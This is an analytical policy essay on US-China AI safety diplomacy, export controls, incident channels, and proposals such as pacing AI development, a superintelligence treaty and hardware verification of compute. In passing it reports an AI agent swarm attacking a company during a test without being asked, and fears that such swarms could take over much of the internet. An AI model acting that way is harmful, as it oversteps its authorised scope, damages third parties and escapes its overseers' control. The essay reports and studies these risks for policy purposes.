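Presidents Biden and Xi first discussed AI at a summit in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would talk about its risks. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The White House's account stressed the concerns its delegation had raised about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account stressed its delegation's objections to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments planned more meetings, but no second round took place before Biden left office.

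When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Bucknall and colleagues write that the two leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. The White House's sentence is narrower, since a government could use AI to sort radar data, or even to suggest targets, and still leave the final decision to a person. The United States had already adopted this policy for its own weapons in 2022, so the statement required no change in US policy. Neither side gave the other a way to check compliance, but each gained a public promise that it could hold the other to.

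Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in 2026, at their meetings in Beijing in May and Washington in September. Before the Washington summit, American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. A White House fact sheet on the summit announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the fact sheet did not define an incident. The governments may therefore disagree about whether to report, for example, the theft of a model or an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers during a test.

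The American side also set limits on what the talks could lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to The Straits Times, Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in his New York speech on 10 November. He described the exchange on testing models and the alert channel, and said the dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. He spoke of sharing test methods as something he expected, not something the governments had done.

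### What the two governments say they agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent had said that the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue. The meeting lasted about an hour, and the two governments described its results on AI differently.

According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary also said both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI. The White House had not yet published its own summary. The American account comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should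 not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that in the same interview he said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

Xi's sentence covers all AI but does not explain what counts as human control. Bessent's covers only military AI. One half of it is a rule that humans should be involved in any military decision, while the other half is about major military actions. A system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself breaks the first rule but perhaps not the second. Both sentences are vaguer than the 2024 statement, which named one decision and one type of weapon. The White House had said in September that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence", but the English-language Chinese accounts of Shenzhen use "artificial intelligence".

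It is unclear whether the dialogue has formally met. The White House said in September that the "next exchange" would take place by November, which seems to count the talks before the Washington summit as the first. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen could count as the next one, though it was not a meeting of specialists with an agenda. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi had also agreed to set up in 2026, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Reports of the summit included no comparable announcement about AI. The incident channel also has no public record of use, so nobody outside the two governments can tell whether it works.

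### New restrictions on the day of the meeting

The American rule restricting China's remote access to advanced chips took effect the day Trump and Xi met. Trump sat between Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, whose departments had both helped draft the rule. China had threatened countermeasures two days earlier. The meeting still went ahead, and the Chinese summary did not mention chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

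So a new act of denial did not stop the leaders from talking about AI safety, just as the mines in Haiphong did not stop the agreement on incidents at sea. In both cases the side under pressure wanted something else from the summit. In 2026 Beijing wanted to prevent further export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to "stop this spiral" and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so. A friendly sentence about AI safety was an easy way for China to help keep relations calm, so it doesn't prove much about how far Beijing would go on safety.

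The timing is also poor evidence of a deliberate American strategy. HeadTopics relays reports that Trump had put off tougher limits on chips, and that he told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". The Straits Times attributes the latest curbs to divisions within the administration. The United States may have combined denial with safety talks because different officials wanted different things.

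China has stopped safety talks to protest about other issues. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after the US House Speaker visited Taiwan, and suspended arms control talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to the island. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI incidents would be little use if one side refused to answer it in a crisis. The Soviet Union kept the hotline and the yearly naval meetings through much worse quarrels, but by then it had come close to nuclear war. The United States and China have had no comparable shock over AI.

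### Which AI safety work could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers from universities and policy institutes, apply reasoning similar to Ding's to technical work on AI safety. They distinguish coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. Almost everything the American and Chinese governments have agreed on AI is coordination in this sense. Researchers in the two countries have gone further and collaborated. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign authors.

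They identify four ways cooperation could go wrong. It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for instance, began as safety research but also made models more useful. Cooperation could also help the rival more than the state that shares. It could reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid. Finally, it could give a partner a chance to do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

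They then judge four areas of work against these risks, and find the first two in the table less difficult than the others.

| Area | Example | Main danger | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims | Checking how much compute a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Checking only facts that both sides already know about; developing the tools in public |
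| Protocols and good practice | A common definition of an AI incident | A country steers the standards to favour its own companies | Writing down what both sides know, which exposes few secrets |
| Shared infrastructure | A joint cluster of computers for safety research | A partner uses it to build more capable or harmful systems, or tampers with it | Sharing only general software for running tests |
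| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Methods for drawing out a model's best performance also improve the model | Testing for less sensitive faults, such as false or biased answers |

The danger in the last row is easy to underestimate. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Evaluators need techniques like this, because a test that misses a model's full ability can make the model look safer than it is. But a developer who learns a new technique can also build it into a product.

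Verification in AI may also prove harder in practice than it looks in principle. It resembles the Joint Verification Experiment and the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, under which countries flew unarmed planes over one another's territory with cameras of an agreed sharpness. The country being overflown could inspect the plane first or insist on supplying its own. Methods of checking how AI developers use chips are at an early stage, and Bucknall and colleagues say that some could require deep knowledge of the hardware. The United States is trying to keep that hardware from China. A check that works without knowledge of a chip's design would avoid the problem, much as the hotline's tapes avoided revealing either side's codes.

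They also don't measure how much each kind of work would improve safety. A topic can be easy to share because it matters little, so their ranking is a guide to what rivals could discuss at low risk, not what they should discuss first. No American or Chinese government project has yet tested their judgements, which rest on reasoning and a few historical parallels.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It also starts from the nuclear locks, and it suggests that the United States would be safer avoiding technical matters and discussing risk management protocols or incident reporting instead. This would exclude most joint research on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues favour. But RAND argues that later cooperation may depend on contact between experts now, as it did with the locks. Discussing protocols would bring officials together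 but would not give engineers the experience of working together that Ding thinks complex technology requires.

By either standard, the incident channel agreed in September is among the safer topics. The exchange on testing that Bessent described is harder to classify. It concerns protocols if officials compare when companies should test a model and who should see the results, but it moves into evaluations if specialists show each other how they get a model to reveal its most dangerous abilities. What one side learns from evaluations could make its own models more capable.

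## How could a state combine denial with safety cooperation?

In one week of November 2026 the United States denied China computing power and talked to it about AI risk, perhaps without anyone planning to combine the two. A state that planned to do both would have to decide what to do with its controls. It could keep them while cooperating on risk, lift them in return for safer conduct, use the time gained from them to slow its own work, or replace them with limits on both countries.

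### Sorting technologies

A state could deny its rival the few technologies that would most help the rival's armed forces and trade in the rest. It could also find and share measures that lower the risk of accidents, regardless of changes to the controls. This approach is closest to present American policy. Sullivan's "small yard, high fence" covers the denial and the trade, and Ding's work on nuclear locks suggests how to choose the measures to share.

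The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, applies this approach to methods for testing AI models. It suggests that officials could discuss broader approaches to testing if direct technical exchange looks too risky. It also expects the United States to learn from China. Chinese researchers have been inventive with far less computing power, so they may make the next advance in testing, and China has spent four years writing the world's most detailed AI regulations.

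China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that safety rules could succeed where economic pressure did not. According to the essay, a decade of tariffs and export controls failed to discipline American companies in China because their business there had become too entrenched. Frontier AI has only about two dozen labs across both countries, most with ties to the state, so governments can still reach the key people. The essay predicts that reaching them will get harder as commercial networks grow.

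The weak point of this design is sorting what to share from what to withhold. For example, software that lets one person supervise a thousand AI agents helps prevent accidents, but it also makes it practical to run that many. A state would have to judge such measures one at a time.

### When to share a safety measure

A simple test compares the harm a measure would prevent with the lead it would cost. The state should share if

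(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*

Here *p*₀ is the chance of a serious accident in the rival's programme without the measure, *p*₁ is the chance with it, *L* is the loss the accident would cause the sharing state, and *C* is the damage to that state's lead, in the same units as *L*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sharing a safety measure with a rival would cut the risk of an accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and that an accident would do 1,000 units of harm to the sharing state. Sharing is then worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units to that state. If the state values the lead it would lose by sharing at 4, it should share. If it values that loss at 15, it should keep the measure to itself unless it can find a version that reveals less. If there is an even chance that the rival would have worked out the measure alone, sharing is worth only 5, which still exceeds a loss of 4.

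The answer can reverse if the measure lets the rival move faster. Suppose the 2 per cent is the risk from one large project, and that the rival, reassured by the new measure, runs three projects instead of one. Each now carries a 1 per cent risk, so the total rises to about 3 per cent. Sharing then raises the state's expected harm by about 10, even if its lead doesn't shrink. But if the rival was going to run three projects anyway, the measure cuts the total risk from about 6 per cent to about 3. That reduces expected harm by roughly 29, so the state should share the measure even if the loss to its lead is 15. The decision depends on what the rival would do without help, which is the hardest of these quantities to know.

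Nobody has a reliable figure for any of the others either. Someone who puts the loss at 10,000 instead of 1,000 will want to share almost everything, while someone who thinks a small lead decides a war will want to share almost nothing. The test can't settle that dispute, but using it requires each side to state which number it is relying on.

### Trading controls for conduct

A state can also offer to lift a specific control if its rival adopts a specific safety measure, such as independent testing of every large model before release. The two governments agree on who will check compliance, and the state restores the control if the rival breaks its promise.

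In the Busan truce of 2025, the United States and China each agreed to ease some export controls in exchange for the other doing the same, but neither promised to make its AI safer. The truce therefore shows only that both are willing to bargain with export rules.

The closest full example is the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its uranium enrichment. In January 2016, after inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps, the powers lifted many of their sanctions. President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

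Rented computing power is a better offer than chips or machines because the state can cut it off at once if the rival breaks the deal. But a rival would rather have the hardware. Beijing refused most of the H200s partly to avoid depending on an American supplier, and it would depend even more on a service that Washington could switch off.

### Why neither side believes the other

Both governments might gain from a deal and still refuse it, because neither can bind itself to keep it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Chinese officials have seen Washington stop and restart sales of the H20 chip within months, and they know the next president can undo any deal this one signs. American officials have seen Beijing break off military and arms control talks over Taiwan.

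Splitting a deal into small steps can make cheating less attractive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a deal is worth 10 to each side. If everything changes hands at once, a side that takes the other's concession and withholds its own gets 15, so both have a reason to cheat. If they split the deal into ten equal exchanges, a side that cheats in the first gets 1.5, but the deal then ends and it loses the other nine exchanges, worth 9 in total.

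A state still gains by cheating in the last exchange, when it has no future exchanges to lose, and a rival that expects this has a reason to cheat one exchange earlier. An arrangement with no fixed end avoids this problem as long as both sides keep expecting to renew it.

Cooperating in small steps works only if both sides value future exchanges enough to keep their word now. If one side thinks that whoever builds self-improving AI first will gain a decisive advantage within two years, later exchanges are worth little to it, and it has more reason to cheat now. So the people who most want a deal, because they most fear an AI race, also have the least reason to expect their rival to keep it.

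### Using denial to buy time

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the leader slow down, using the lead that denial protects. He published the essay in September, alarmed that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

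He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. He thinks such a delay would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones fail.

His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes the essay's four levels of coordination with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to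 a full pause.

Denial protects the leading state while that state slows its own development. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington in an essay not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) summarised his third step as coordinating with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic had already argued for protecting the lead in computing power on the grounds that the countries ahead in AI can shape its rules.

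If the leader slows down while the follower keeps its pace, the extra time the leader gains before the follower catches up equals its lead, however much it slows. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If it drops to half speed, the follower catches up after twelve months. The leader has done six months of work in that time, so it has gained six months. If it drops to a quarter of its speed, the follower catches up after eight months, in which the leader has done two months of work, so it has again gained six.

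The best Chinese models are about half a year behind, so slowing alone would give the United States about half a year, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. Tighter controls could add to that, but in ChinaTalk's model the delay reaches six months only by the end of 2028, and Amodei's fears in September were about the coming year. The modeled delay is also in computing power, and it may not delay models by as much.

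The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies could also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to work from. The effect would be greatest on developers that rely on distillation. The essay also suggests starting with domestic regulation and then extending it abroad, which would let Washington begin without Beijing's participation.

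The gains are also temporary. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that hardware would be the American advantage "for the next several years", and that controls matter while China cannot yet make the technology itself. If the controls also help Chinese chipmakers, as the evidence on toolmakers suggests, a leader that uses them to gain time now loses some of it in later years.

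Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead concerns, how long it must last, and what China would do if it saw the United States gaining an overwhelming advantage. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since the controls he recommends hold back Anthropic's competitors.

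The greatest weakness of Amodei's plan is that a government may restrict a rival's access without limiting its own AI development, which would leave only ordinary denial. In September Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). By November his administration had restricted remote access, one of the measures Amodei asked for, while Amodei was still outlining the legislation that would set a pace at home. Leicht and Singer (2026) add in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry has not agreed on what to slow. A limit could apply to what models can do, the computing power used in training, or how companies divide their resources between running current models and developing new ones.

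### Does denial destroy the trust that talks need?

Within two days, Beijing rejected the idea of a slowdown. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, objected that Amodei accepts that pacing AI will eventually need China's cooperation, yet openly wants to widen the American lead.

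Denial may also make accidents more likely. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports on an editorial in the state-run Global Times, which warned that excluding China from AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI. The editorial had a political purpose, but its warning is plausible. A developer rushing to make up for missing chips may cut testing first, and engineers who can't meet foreign colleagues won't hear about those colleagues' mistakes. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that U.S.-China competition, including American efforts to slow Chinese companies, has impeded work on an international safety framework.

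The language that accompanies denial can itself make cooperation harder. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci accepts that the case for export controls may be sound. But he doubts that China will negotiate after Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has called it a "grave danger", and he cites a study in which describing an adversary negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. A state could keep its controls while describing the shared danger in terms its rival might accept.

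Supporters of controls reply that leverage brings a rival to talks. The Chinese government kept talking after the remote-access rule, apparently because it wanted to prevent further controls. But Washington could still choose not to impose those controls, whereas a control that a state has promised never to lift gives the rival nothing to bargain for. Amodei wants to keep the chip controls whatever China does about safety, so his version of denial gives up most of that leverage.

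Attending a meeting is also much easier than accepting a limit. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that talks need mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. That seems right for an incident channel, because each government wants to know whether a strange attack on its networks is deliberate. It is less clearly right for a slowdown, which requires each government to believe that the other has slowed too.

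Leicht and Singer think Beijing's rejection reflects current politics and could change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The New Indian Express column reaches a similar conclusion from a game-theory preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the preprint's scenarios, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the column, that scenario ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its chip supply falls. Chip controls could still slow the sprint, making it less dangerous to a leader that has paused. But if the model is right, evidence about accidents would do more than controls to make China want to slow down, and Washington could offer that evidence without selling it chips.

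### A limit on both sides

Scientists and campaigners who think that any race to superhuman AI is too dangerous want both countries to stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty to achieve this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its governing council from the start.

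The treaty would prohibit training a model using more than 10²⁴ calculations. For training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and would have to let the coalition monitor the work. Smaller training runs would require neither.

This is a severe limit. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times what the treaty would allow, and the largest Chinese model took about twenty times the limit. People could still use existing models.

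To enforce the limits, the coalition would find the world's AI chips through company records, intelligence agencies, electricity use and surprise inspections, and would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. At the speed given earlier for the H100, a hidden group of 16 running continuously could reach the lower limit of 10²² calculations in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

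Better training methods would let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation, so the treaty would also restrict some AI research. The coalition would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Denial would continue in a new form, with members withholding AI chips and the means of making them from countries outside the agreement. Countries that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, a version of trading access for conduct.

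Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors, cost industry money and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They concede that no government currently has the political will for it. They think an American pause alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and propose reaching the full treaty in stages.

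Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has suggested a much milder approach, with constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat talks on reducing risk as if they were an arms control negotiation. A dispute over limits could then delay simpler measures that require no limits, such as warnings about incidents.

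### What verification hardware can do

The strength of a treaty on AI would depend on how well countries could check compliance. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. The New Indian Express column uses this precedent to criticise Amodei's proposed "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Satellites could count the missiles limited by the American–Soviet treaties he offers as a model, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

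*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of using hardware to monitor AI work, verify claims about it or enforce limits, and the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed.

Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips each customer uses and for how long, but they don't cover chips that a company or government runs in its own building. Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether it is training AI or modelling the climate. Software that examines patterns of power and network use has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, on systems whose operators were not trying to hide anything.

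Even a detector that is 95 per cent accurate would cause trouble for inspectors looking for something rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 computing jobs break a treaty, and the detector correctly identifies 95 per cent of both the illegal and the lawful jobs. It would catch 19 of the 20 illegal jobs but also raise false alarms about 49 of the 980 lawful ones. Fewer than three in ten alarms would be real, and each false one could start a diplomatic quarrel or reveal a company's secrets to inspectors.

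A counter inside each chip would be far better, because it could record how many calculations the chip had done. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software could tamper with them. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip and require each one to approve further work. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and about four more years to bring them into widespread use. By that estimate, the counters would be common between 2032 and 2034 if work began now.

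Counters on chips might arrive too late to be useful. Governments can impose them worldwide only while a few factories make all the advanced chips, and Ansari expects that period to end at around the time the counters would arrive. Export controls could shorten it by giving Chinese chipmakers more reason to build factories that Washington does not control. A treaty with China as a full partner could require Chinese factories to fit counters too, but American officials would then have to trust or inspect those factories.

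Ansari thinks the hardware only has to show signs of tampering, because a government with good laboratories can probably break into any chip it holds. The IAEA uses seals and cameras at nuclear sites for the same purpose. An inspector who finds a broken seal knows that something has happened, even without knowing what.

Until such chips exist, inspectors would need regular physical access to data centres, as Scher and colleagues propose for the early years of their treaty. Neither government has offered this access. In a letter reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the missing tools. Leicht and Singer counted nearly 1,400 signatures. The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now, so governments that reject a slowdown could still agree to pay for the research.

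| Design | What happens to the controls | Who proposes or practises it | What someone has to check | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort technologies | They stay, and cooperation runs alongside | Sullivan, Carnegie Endowment | Very little | Many safety measures also improve capability |
| Trade controls for conduct | The state lifts them step by step | Both governments in the Busan truce, though not for safety | Whether the rival keeps its promise | Neither side can bind its successors |
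| Buy time | They stay or tighten while the leader slows | Amodei | Whether the leader's own companies slow down | The lead is short, and the leader may not slow |
| Limit both sides | Members aim them at outsiders | Scher and colleagues | Chips and research worldwide | The tools and the political will are missing |

### Provisions that would help

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September fits all four designs. Amodei applauded it in a footnote to his November essay. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes people who want countries to build early-warning and incident-reporting systems now, because it may be too late if they wait for a catastrophe.

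The channel should stay open when the two governments quarrel over other matters. They could agree that neither will suspend it in protest, and could staff it with technical officials who exchange test messages every day, so that a missed message would indicate a fault. They should also define what counts as an incident, which the September announcement did not do. A short list would be enough at first, and could include an AI agent attacking computers in the other country, or thieves obtaining the weights of a model that can find weaknesses in software.

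Incident reports also need protection from law enforcement. Suppose a Chinese company has trained a model on smuggled Nvidia chips, and the model starts attacking foreign networks. The company will keep quiet if reporting the attacks would put it on the Entity List. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976 by having pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish pilots, except for crimes and accidents. Governments could copy this by keeping incident reports away from the officials who enforce export controls, though some smugglers might escape punishment as a result.

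A government should state the aim of each control. The Reagan administration's ban on pipeline equipment had too many aims for Soviet leaders to know what would end it. If a government says a control is meant to delay a weapon, it can later judge whether it did. If it says it wants a concession, the rival knows what to offer. Stating an aim can also have drawbacks, as Lutnick's remark about addicting Chinese developers showed.

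Review dates let the government compare a control's results with its aim. Before imposing the control, officials could write down how much computing power they expect the rival to have in two years with and without it. At the review, they could then test that forecast instead of arguing about whether the rival's progress shows that the control backfired. A control could also lapse unless officials renew it, which would make a promise to lift it more believable. However, companies will lobby hard before every review, and the rival may simply wait for the date.

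Finally, any threshold should change as the technology advances, in a direction that depends on the threshold's purpose. Ansari notes that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, and that the European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. If that pace continues, frontier models will typically use sixteen times as much computing power in two years, and a fixed threshold will cover many models that are no longer unusual. Researchers whom Ansari cites want to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. An export limit meant to keep a rival a fixed distance behind should also rise.

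A limit on computing power meant to prevent dangerous abilities should fall as methods improve. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a cap of 10²⁴ calculations would allow abilities that take 8 × 10²⁴ today, which is more than DeepSeek used for R1. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose could change its thresholds for this reason, among others. The two governments would have to agree in advance on a procedure for lowering the cap, because by the time they needed it, one of them might be about to benefit from the old cap.
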